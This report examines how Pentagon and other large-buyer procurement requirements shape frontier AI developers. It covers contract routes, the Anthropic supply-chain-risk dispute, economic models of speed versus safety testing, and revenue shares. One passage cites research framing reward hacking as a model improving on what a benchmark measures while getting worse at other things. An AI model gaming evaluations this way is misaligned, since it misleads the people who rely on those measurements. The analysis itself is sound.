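# How large buyers' requirements shape what frontier AI developers build and release

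## Who buys frontier AI and how a purchase sets terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Besides selling subscriptions to the public, they sell to governments and large firms, which buy enough to set conditions. A purchase requirement is a condition for choosing a supplier or signing a contract, such as a security certificate, a delivery date or a right to use the product in a certain way. A developer can meet some requirements by signing a document, but others take engineering work, and the result may reach customers who never asked for it. The question throughout this report is when large buyers' requirements change what frontier developers build and release, rather than just the paperwork.

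Much of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has put its requirements for frontier AI in writing and has fallen out publicly with one supplier over them. President Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, although officially changing the name requires an act of Congress. Documents from 2026 use both names.

### The buyers

Defence ministries buy models for office work, intelligence analysis and military planning. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a variant of the commercial model adapted for government customers.

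Civilian agencies also buy frontier AI, often for drafting, summarizing and research. *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (Breaking Defense, 2025) lists NASA, the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the state of Pennsylvania among OpenAI's public-sector customers. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for many federal agencies. In August 2025, it agreed with OpenAI on a price of $1 per agency for ChatGPT Enterprise (GSA, 2025).

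Large companies buy the same models for their staff or build them into their own products, mostly on private terms. The government's choices may influence theirs. A news report on LexisNexis described government contracts as a way for OpenAI to attract large corporate clients, who often see sensitive public-sector work as a sign of reliability.

Cloud platforms and software firms stand between the developer and the final user. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and resell access to models on it. OpenAI revised its agreement with Microsoft so that rival clouds could also sell its models to national security customers. Software firms build a model into a larger product. The best-known case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a data platform that the US military uses in its operations. Claude entered secure government systems through Anthropic's partnership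 with Palantir and AWS, which R&D World dates to November 2024. A Pentagon requirement may therefore reach a developer through a business customer that has to satisfy it.

### From need to use

A government purchase goes from a need to criteria, an award, a contract and a security authorization before anyone uses the product. Officials can add a requirement at any of these stages, and its effect depends on the stage.

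A buyer's stated need can be very broad. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hired OpenAI to develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and office work. That wording leaves the two sides to settle most of the design in later talks.

A buyer's selection criteria determine who can win a contract, so developers that want the business have to prepare to meet them before any contract exists. Outsiders often cannot see these criteria. In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked how the Pentagon had picked eight companies for its classified networks that May, and why it had included Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model.

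Headlines about an award usually give its ceiling, the most the government may spend. The sum the government legally commits, or "obligates", can be far smaller. The Department of Defense, in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), valued the OpenAI agreement at $200 million and obligated $1,999,998 on signing, about 1% of the ceiling. In March 2026, HigherGov, a commercial database of contract records, still showed about $2.0 million obligated, with the end date moved to June 2027. Those records may omit later spending because agreements of this type are exempt from some of the usual disclosure rules.

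The contract then sets what the developer must deliver and what the customer may do with it. Before a model can run on a government network, the system also needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's formal decision that it is secure enough to run there. How much proof the official requires depends on the data involved. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

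Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude for Levels 4 and 5 through FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services. Some of the checks have to be repeated for every new model, because Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations each time. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. A buyer that wants newer models sooner has to either repeat these checks more often or cut them back.

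Use can begin long after the earlier steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the only model. Officials expected Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, cleared for Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was not added, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms.

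Access to a model through a government portal also doesn't give staff everything the model can do. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface through which other software calls a model, and that the official could not build agents on it. The official estimated that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that a department can hold contracts with the leading developers while its staff use tools much less capable than the commercial products.

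### Contract types

The legal route used for a purchase strongly affects whose terms govern it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*.

Most federal AI buying is commercial purchasing under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 limits how far an agency may depart from customary market practice, so the starting point is the developer's standard terms, including its usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the developer has to agree and will often want something in return.

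Agencies have even less room to negotiate terms when they add an AI feature, such as Microsoft's Copilot, to software they already license. The existing licence covers the new feature, and changing the AI terms would mean reopening the whole deal. Agencies also have little room when they order from the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue of offers with pre-negotiated terms that includes the $1 ChatGPT, because they generally cannot override a usage policy already in the master agreement. Under FAR Part 15, an agency can negotiate tailored terms on nearly everything, but the procedure is slower and more burdensome, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

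Other Transaction agreements fall outside the FAR. Congress allows them for research, prototypes and some production. The two sides negotiate the terms, so an agency can seek broad rights and a developer can seek restrictions. OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon show how much the terms can vary. At the time of the June 2025 award, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to comply with the company's usage policies, which ruled out developing or using weapons. The contract language that OpenAI published in early 2026 permits "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law and to safety and oversight protocols. The public sees little of this bargaining. As the journalist Jack Poulson noted, Other Transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database.

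When a model reaches the government inside another contractor's product, the Pentagon has a contract with that firm, known as the prime contractor, which has a separate contract with the developer. Anthropic's restrictions reached the Pentagon this way. By January 2026, the usage policy its platform partners had accepted was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means to alter or shut off a model once someone else was running it.

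Neither the commercial nor the negotiated routes simply favor one side. Tillipman argues that commercial purchasing also leaves the government short of protections it needs, such as audit rights, transparency, control over its data and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. She considers this the more serious failure and the dispute over usage policies a symptom of it.

### The July 2025 agreements

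On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's award was its agreement from the previous month; the other three were new. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with limited supervision instead of answering one question at a time. The new money was for prototypes. Military staff already had general access to commercial models by other routes, including Maven and an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage.

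All four awards were Other Transaction agreements. Their contents were mostly not public until The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototype tools for purposes from logistics to intelligence and combat, and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets drawn from its own work, along with briefings on missions and threats meant "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the department's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulation exercises.

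These clauses give buyers a way to influence developers without formal requirements, because a company that receives a customer's test data and hears about its problems in detail can adjust its models in response. The agreements did anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. However, the documents are heavily redacted and record what the parties planned, so they do not establish that any developer changed a model as a result. OpenAI's visible change at the time was organizational, as it launched OpenAI for Government on the day of its award to bring its public-sector work together (OpenAI, 2025).

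### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum to the department's senior leaders and commanders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It called for vendors' latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", also a primary criterion. Officials had 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language, which lets the department use a model for anything the law permits, to every contract for AI services. A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive requirements that no statute imposes, and offices were to be quicker to accept one another's authorizations to operate. CDAO was to measure speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions, and future funding would depend mainly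 on the last two. Programme managers were to insist on modular designs, so that the department could replace one component without the prime contractor's help. Hegseth also ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, with first demonstrations within six months, and called for more computing capacity, wider access to military data and faster hiring. Two companion memos of the same date reorganized the department's main data platform and made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the department's only chief technology officer. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarizes both memos for contractors.

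At least one of these demands was older than the memo. In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Google, OpenAI and xAI reached follow-up agreements for classified networks. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of a supply chain risk designation in March 2026 and then cancelled its contracts with the company. Such a designation excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems on security grounds. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected its challenge to the designation under a separate statute.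 Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

The Pentagon meanwhile widened its list of suppliers. In May 2026 the eight companies were AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so the list included cloud platforms and a chip maker as well as frontier developers. Warren complained that Congress had learned almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month.

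## When a purchase requirement becomes a target

A purchase requirement becomes a target when it changes how a developer spends effort or what it releases, even though no law demands it. Whether this happens depends on what the developer would have done without the requirement. For example, the Pentagon demands new models within 30 days of their public release. That demand is a target for a developer that takes engineers off other work to meet the date, but not for one that already delivers that quickly.

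The change may be limited to a government version of the model. If it reaches other customers or the whole product line, it is also a spillover. Outsiders rarely see what a developer had planned before the buyer stated its requirement, so they have to infer it. If the developer changes course soon after a new requirement, that is some evidence that the requirement became a target. The evidence is stronger if rivals that don't sell to that buyer did not change course.

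### Laws, standards, prices and benchmarks

A law binds every company within its scope, including those with no interest in government business, while contract terms bind only the parties who signed them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that contract terms also lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Contract terms can change quickly. OpenAI announced amendments on domestic surveillance within days of its Pentagon deal in early 2026, after a public backlash. A developer can also turn a contract down, although Anthropic's experience shows that a developer that refuses may lose much more than the sale.

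The distinction becomes less clear when an agency puts the same term into all its contracts. The General Services Administration has drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" use requirement to civilian purchases. *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) describes Pentagon requirements as potential "de facto rules" that spread beyond military systems. A developer that doesn't sell to any agency could still ignore these requirements.

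A technical standard is a shared specification for building or testing something. It can exist without any purchase, but a buyer can write it into a contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example from American prisons. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and a 1990 contract in Tennessee required a private operator to earn the association's accreditation within two years. Most of the standards required a prison to have written rules on a subject but did not specify what the rules should say. A supplier can meet that kind of standard largely with paperwork, even when a contract makes it compulsory.

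Prices give developers a gradual incentive. If customers pay more for faster models, each improvement brings in a little more money, and a developer can decide how much faster to go. A requirement often sets a threshold instead. Under a strict 30-day rule, a model that arrives on day 31 fails, while one that arrives on day 10 may earn nothing extra. But Hegseth made the 30 days a "primary procurement criterion" without saying how much weight it should carry, so officials could also give faster suppliers higher scores. The requirement would then work more like a price.

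Developers compare their models on public benchmarks, which are published tests. They may train for a high score to impress customers or researchers, even if no buyer has asked for one. Hegseth's order to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" would make a test score part of the buying decision. That score becomes a target only if developers change their models to raise it.

### Five premises and their weak points

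The argument that a large buyer's requirement changes a developer's work needs four premises. The further claim that safety suffers needs a fifth.

1. The requirement is clear enough to check.
2. The buyer enforces it.
3. The sale matters enough to change the developer's decisions.
4. Meeting the requirement draws on staff, time or models that other work also needs.
5. The work that gives way is safety work that the buyer does not measure.

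Officials can check the 30-day rule by comparing two dates, once they have agreed on what counts as deployment. "Model objectivity" had no definition when Hegseth made it a primary criterion, so developers had no clear standard to build toward. Vague demands may still influence developers, because a company that is unsure what officials will accept may change more than a precise rule would have required. The July 2025 agreements also let the Pentagon give developers test data and mission briefings, which could steer a model without any formal requirement. Such influence is plausible, but a company can also respond to a vague demand with only a vague assurance, and outsiders would find the influence very hard to trace.

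Enforcement begins inside the buyer's organization. In its memo, the Department of War told CDAO to rank AI projects by speed and impact and to report on them every month to the deputy secretary. Officials under that pressure will probably pass it on to suppliers. However, if every supplier misses the deadline, a department that needs the models must accept them late. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30-day rule with the 18 months that Microsoft took to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud.

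The Pentagon enforced its demand for any lawful use, although it depended heavily on Anthropic. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude running until they had a replacement. A requirement is much easier to enforce when at least one serious rival can meet it, and the department had other suppliers willing to accept the term, which made its threat more credible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

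A government sale may matter little to a frontier developer, since these companies have many other customers and their government sales vary in size. Some hardly sell anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names Safe Superintelligence as a company that prioritizes neither business customers nor releasing a product. But a contract's value can understate what a developer stands to lose. According to Axios, Anthropic's lawyer told a court in March 2026 that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. The lawyer had reason to stress the damage, and a supply chain risk designation is far harsher than a lost bid, but private customers do pay attention to how the government treats a supplier.

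A purchase requirement affects a developer's other work when both draw on the same resources. Engineers who prepare a model for a classified network can't spend those hours on the next model. But a developer with enough notice can hire more people or leave the work to a partner. Cloud providers and the Pentagon already run their own evaluations of each new Claude model, so a tighter schedule might put more pressure on their testers than on Anthropic's. Extra staff help less when the buyer wants a change in the model's behaviour. A company that trains one model for all its customers then has to change it for everyone or maintain a separate government version.

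Finally, the safety claim depends on what the buyer measures. Hegseth ordered metrics for speed, usage and effect on missions, but none for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The Department of War memo listed test and evaluation among the areas in which officials should eliminate "blockers", and it treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Much safety work therefore matters in a product, but the buyer neither checks nor pays for it, just as hospitals that buy generic drugs at the lowest price neither check nor pay for reliable supply.

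Yet a developer could cut back on something other than safety work, such as a consumer feature. Developers also have their own reasons to test, including their reputation and other customers' demands. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some may nevertheless see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. This premise is the hardest to establish from public documents because it requires knowing which tests a company skipped that it would otherwise have run.

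### Speed and testing in the multitask model

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent for several tasks but can measure only some of them well. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Teachers might teach these things less even if they worked harder overall.

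A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could happen at an AI developer. The developer puts effort *s* into speed of delivery and effort *t* into safety testing, at a total cost of

½*s*² + ½*t*² + *k*·*s*·*t*

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort cost more than the last. The final term connects the two tasks. If *k* is positive, more work on speed raises the cost of testing, and the tasks are substitutes. If *k* is negative, it lowers that cost, and they are complements.

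The buyer gives the developer a fixed reward for each unit of speed. The developer also gets a fixed reward for each unit of testing, which represents all its other reasons to test, including professional pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without extra pay.

The developer adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. That unit costs *s* + *k*·*t* for speed and *t* + *k*·*s* for testing. If *k* is 0.5 and both rewards are 6, the developer chooses 4 units of each, because 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

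Now the buyer raises the reward for speed to 9. Speed rises to 8 and testing falls to 2, the only values that fit both conditions, since 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. The developer does more work in total, and the reward for testing hasn't changed, but the amount of testing has halved because the added work on speed makes each unit of testing harder to do. At a speed reward of 12, the developer would stop testing altogether.

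The result depends on *k*:

| Value of *k* | Effort when both rewards are 6 | Effort when the speed reward is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | speed 4, testing 4 | speed 8, testing 2 |
| 0 | speed 6, testing 6 | speed 9, testing 6 |
| −0.5 | speed 12, testing 12 | speed 16, testing 14 |

In an AI laboratory, *k* is positive when preparing a release and testing the model for dangerous behaviour compete for the same resources. The same engineers may do both jobs, both may need the same computing power, or a fixed date may leave less time with the finished model. *k* is close to zero if a separate team with its own budget does the testing and the release doesn't have to wait for it. *k* can be negative if the developer builds automated tools that check and release new versions, because these tools speed up delivery and also make every safety test less work to run.

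The same company can have a different *k* at different times. It could hire staff or build tools if it had a year's notice of a new requirement, but it would have to move people from other projects if it had only a month's. The effect of a speed requirement on testing therefore has to be measured for each developer and cannot be inferred just from the buyer rewarding speed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how much a principal should pay for the measurable task. In this simplified version, which leaves out measurement error, the best reward for speed is the value of a unit of speed to the buyer minus *k* times the value of a unit of testing. If a unit of speed is worth 9, a unit of testing is worth 6, and *k* is 0.5, the buyer should pay 6 for speed. Paying the full 9 would reduce the combined gain of buyer and developer from 60 to 54, because the lost testing is worth more than the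 added speed after costs. If *k* is −0.5, the buyer should pay 12, more than the speed itself is worth, because the payment also increases testing.

Sometimes it is best not to reward the measurable task at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this idea to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner also wants careful work and helpful advice, which are hard to measure, and a builder paid extra for speed might neglect both. Rewards for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a delivery deadline for AI models is safer when the buyer can test the models well.

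Another remedy is to divide the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal does best by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another. It can then reward the first agent strongly without drawing effort away from the other tasks. A buyer of AI could require speed from the developer and pay an independent evaluator to test the result. The Pentagon's own evaluations partly serve this purpose. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that some tasks don't separate cleanly, since a worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care. An outside evaluator may find a dangerous behaviour in a model, but normally only the developer can retrain the model.

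The same problem can arise when a developer trains a model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems, with the system as the agent and its designer as the principal. A model trained to do well on a buyer's benchmark may get better at what the benchmark measures and worse at something else.

### Qualities that a contract cannot specify

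In the multitask model, the difficulty is measurement. Hart and colleagues examined contracts for services whose quality both sides can see but can't prove to a court, and where no one could have listed in advance every situation that might matter. Such contracts are incomplete, so the supplier can fulfil every clause and still provide something worse than the buyer wanted.

In their model, the supplier can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cutting costs usually lowers quality somewhat without breaching the contract. A private contractor keeps all the savings and bears none of the loss in quality, so it cuts costs further than would be best for the two sides together. It also invests too little in improvements, because it has to negotiate with the government to be paid for them, and the two sides split the gain equally.

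The paper compares private providers with government employees, who need permission to cut costs or improve quality and so have weaker incentives to do either. In the model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower. Quality is lower when cost cutting does serious damage and there is little room for improvement.

In the model of Hart and colleagues, cost cutting harms quality directly, even if the supplier has plenty of staff for both kinds of work. The argument about AI therefore depends less on shared resources. A developer that skips a round of safety testing to meet a date saves both time and money. If the contract doesn't mention that round, the buyer has no claim against the developer, whatever the value of *k*.

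The paper's main evidence comes from prisons. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, largely because their guards earned about 15% less. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones. Over 15 months, the private prison recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public prisons recorded 21 and 51. The state still rated all three very highly and gave the injury figures little weight because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. Hart and colleagues called the evidence suggestive and said no systematic data existed.

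They also described an immigration detention centre in New Jersey where a riot broke out in 1995. The contract specified what kinds of workers the operator, ESMOR, should hire, but the company stayed within those terms while employing people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke the contract's rules on training, and the immigration service didn't do all it could to enforce them. Clearer wording would have dealt with the hiring problem, but the training problem required the buyer to enforce its existing rules more firmly.

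Weapons are an important counterexample, especially for a defence ministry. Hart and colleagues thought private suppliers were the better choice there because innovation matters enormously and the buyer can set precise performance requirements, such as a missile's range. Officials can also test some properties of an AI model, such as its response time or its accuracy on a fixed set of documents. But they buy a general-purpose model partly for tasks no one has thought of yet, and the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI described its needs only very broadly. For those uses, buying a frontier model is probably more like contracting out a prison than buying a missile.

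Competition can make up for some of the gaps in a contract. If customers can judge quality and switch suppliers easily, a supplier that cuts quality loses money, even if the contract allows it. Hegseth's demand for modular systems could help by making switching easier, but it would do little for qualities the department can't judge.

### Customers who pay for accidents

Customers may also push a supplier towards safety without setting a formal requirement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays a penalty or its reputation suffers. The provider is not liable, and its reputation is not damaged.

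The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes with the other firms for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* reflects how quickly more training data reduces accidents. *N* is the amount of safety data used to train the firm's model. It includes both the firm's own data and the provider's, but the provider's data counts for less because general data fits each firm's work less well.

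Tsoy finds that the provider may invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing. A safer model saves the firms money, and the provider can recover some of that saving through higher fees. Because it can't recover all of it, the provider may invest less than would maximize the industry's total profits. The firms would all gain by paying the provider to invest more, but this doesn't happen by itself because each firm bargains separately.

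Competition, by contrast, generally leads each firm to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. When the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but the total does not fall. A provider with enough customers may do all of the safety training, since the same work benefits every customer. But competition does not always raise total investment in safety, because it also reduces the profits that firms gain from a safer model.

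If a regulator moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. Competition between providers lowers fees, also without changing investment. If firms use a model that anyone can download and run, total safety investment is generally lower because they no longer benefit from a provider's continuing work. A minimum safety level either raises investment or has no effect, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. In Tsoy's analysis, a regulator sets this minimum, though a large buyer could impose a similar one in its contracts.

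In the earlier example of speed and testing, pressure from customers like these would raise the reward for testing. With *k* at 0.5 and a speed reward of 9, the testing reward would have to rise from 6 to 7.5 to keep testing at 4. Tsoy's model is theoretical and uses no data on actual companies, so it is unknown whether real customers push that hard. The model assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful and that AI gives firms a cost advantage too small to drive competitors out of business. It covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes.

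Customers' pressure for better models depends above all on whether accidents harm the customers themselves. The Pentagon is harmed when a model miscalculates the supplies for an exercise, so it has good reason to want a better model. It is harmed much less when a model helps officials watch the wrong person. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weakest where the harm falls on outsiders, or where it is so rare that no customer has yet experienced it.

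## How much weight a buyer carries

A buyer's requirement can change a developer's work only if the developer would lose something by refusing. The simplest measure of that loss is revenue, and by revenue the Pentagon is a very small customer.

### The Pentagon's share of revenue

Each of the four awards announced in July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, it would provide 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annual revenue higher, which lowers the share to 0.4%. The government had obligated only roughly $2.0 million by March 2026, which is less than half an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

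Anthropic earned $16.956 billion in the same quarter, which *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) converts to about $67.8 billion a year. The $200 million ceiling is 0.3% of that, an even smaller share. Anthropic also reports a "run rate", which multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times the monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can inflate it. On 31 October 2026 the run rate was about $81 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $200 million in less than a day.

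The government's full share must be larger, because these awards don't include the Pentagon's use of Claude through Palantir and AWS or civilian agencies' own agreements. But the government would have to spend about $4 billion a year on Claude to make up even 5% of Anthropic's October run rate.

The same award mattered much more when Anthropic signed it. The company's revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, $200 million was almost 9% of a year's revenue. A buyer's financial weight can therefore fall by a factor of nearly 30 in little more than a year, even if its budget stays the same. It also differs between suppliers, and a start-up such as Reflection has far more reason than a larger company to shape its work around a $200 million customer.

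A developer can still expect to gain more from a contract than its immediate revenue. A prototype agreement may lead to a much larger production contract, and a developer may accept a demanding term to keep its chance of winning that contract. The Pentagon can also harm a developer in ways unrelated to the contract's size.

### Exclusion and the other customers

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk affected companies that had no part in the dispute. According to Axios, it required firms to stop using Claude in work directly tied to the department. A contractor with both military and civilian business could keep using Claude only in its civilian business. Some may have found it simpler to drop Claude altogether, and firms hoping for defence work later had a reason to do the same.

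By March 2026, at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel, according to Anthropic's lawyer. They ranged from pharmaceutical to financial technology companies. That is a large number compared with the roughly 950 customers that were paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year in autumn 2025, although some of the 100 may have been smaller, and those that asked to pause had not yet cancelled. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Anthropic made this forecast while seeking urgent relief, which required it to show serious harm.

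Microsoft, which also sells to the Pentagon, agreed with Anthropic that the matter was urgent. It asked the court for a temporary restraining order, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to alter their products and contracts "immediately", which could "hamper" soldiers. Microsoft wanted to avoid the expense of those changes itself, but a major defence supplier had little to gain from publicly opposing its customer unless that expense was substantial.

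The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers, as public support for its position raised downloads of the Claude app. But consumers are a small part of Anthropic's business, so the downloads probably did little to offset any loss of business customers.

Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than almost anyone expected. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives run rates for the end of 2025 and late May 2026. The February figure comes from Particle News, the early second-quarter figure from InterCapital, and the last two from Ehsan, who calculated the September figure.

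| Date | Anthropic's run rate | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 2.2% |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Early in the second quarter | $30 billion | 0.7% |
| Late May | $47 billion | 0.4% |
| 30 September | $71 billion | 0.3% |
| 31 October | $81 billion | 0.2% |

The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. In November, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

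Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer, from more than doubling between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to several recent models that users disliked, data retention problems with the model Claude Fable, and a strong rival model from OpenAI. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip, but he doesn't list the Pentagon as a cause.

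The exclusion may still have slowed Anthropic's growth, and customers who were waiting for the courts may have postponed their decision. The company was also short of computing power in the spring. When a developer can't serve all its demand, a departing customer frees capacity for another, so revenue hardly falls. An excluded developer with spare capacity would lose much more revenue from the same departures.

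In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argued in March that companies selling access to large models had lost their economic advantage to freely downloadable ones, and that Anthropic's designation was speeding up a decline already under way. Anthropic's run rate was nearly six times higher in October than in February, which counts against that prediction.

Yet the effect of a threat depends on what developers expect. In March 2026, Anthropic was warning of losses in the billions, and its rivals had to decide whether to accept the Pentagon's terms without knowing that an excluded developer could prosper. Anthropic's prospectus still warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include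 human extinction*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows what Anthropic considers possible but is weak evidence of actual losses.

### Terms that others copy

A small buyer can also carry more weight if other buyers adopt its terms, because a developer that refuses them then risks losing all of those buyers' business. The General Services Administration's draft clause would set common terms for civilian agencies, and contractors that build a model into their own products have to pass on whatever terms the Pentagon sets for them. A developer willing to give up $200 million may hesitate to give up the whole federal market and the firms that serve it.

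A clause is easiest to copy when it creates no extra work for the next buyer. An agency can paste in a sentence that widens its own rights, but a demand for new models within 30 days requires staff who can test and install them. Private companies have less reason to copy either kind of clause. A bank has no use for a clause about military operations, and after Anthropic's exclusion the bank's lawyers might well ask for something different, such as a right to end the contract if the government bars the supplier. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "extra contractual protections", which suggests that the company expects such requests. So a government requirement can change private contracts even when no private buyer wants the same thing.

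### Prestige and access

Companies may also take government work as a sign of reliability, and Anthropic's experience tests how much this matters. Its models were the first on the military's classified networks, and companies kept buying them after it publicly lost that position. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to an early focus on business customers, who could judge Claude from their own use. Official approval probably matters more for a developer whose product buyers haven't tried.

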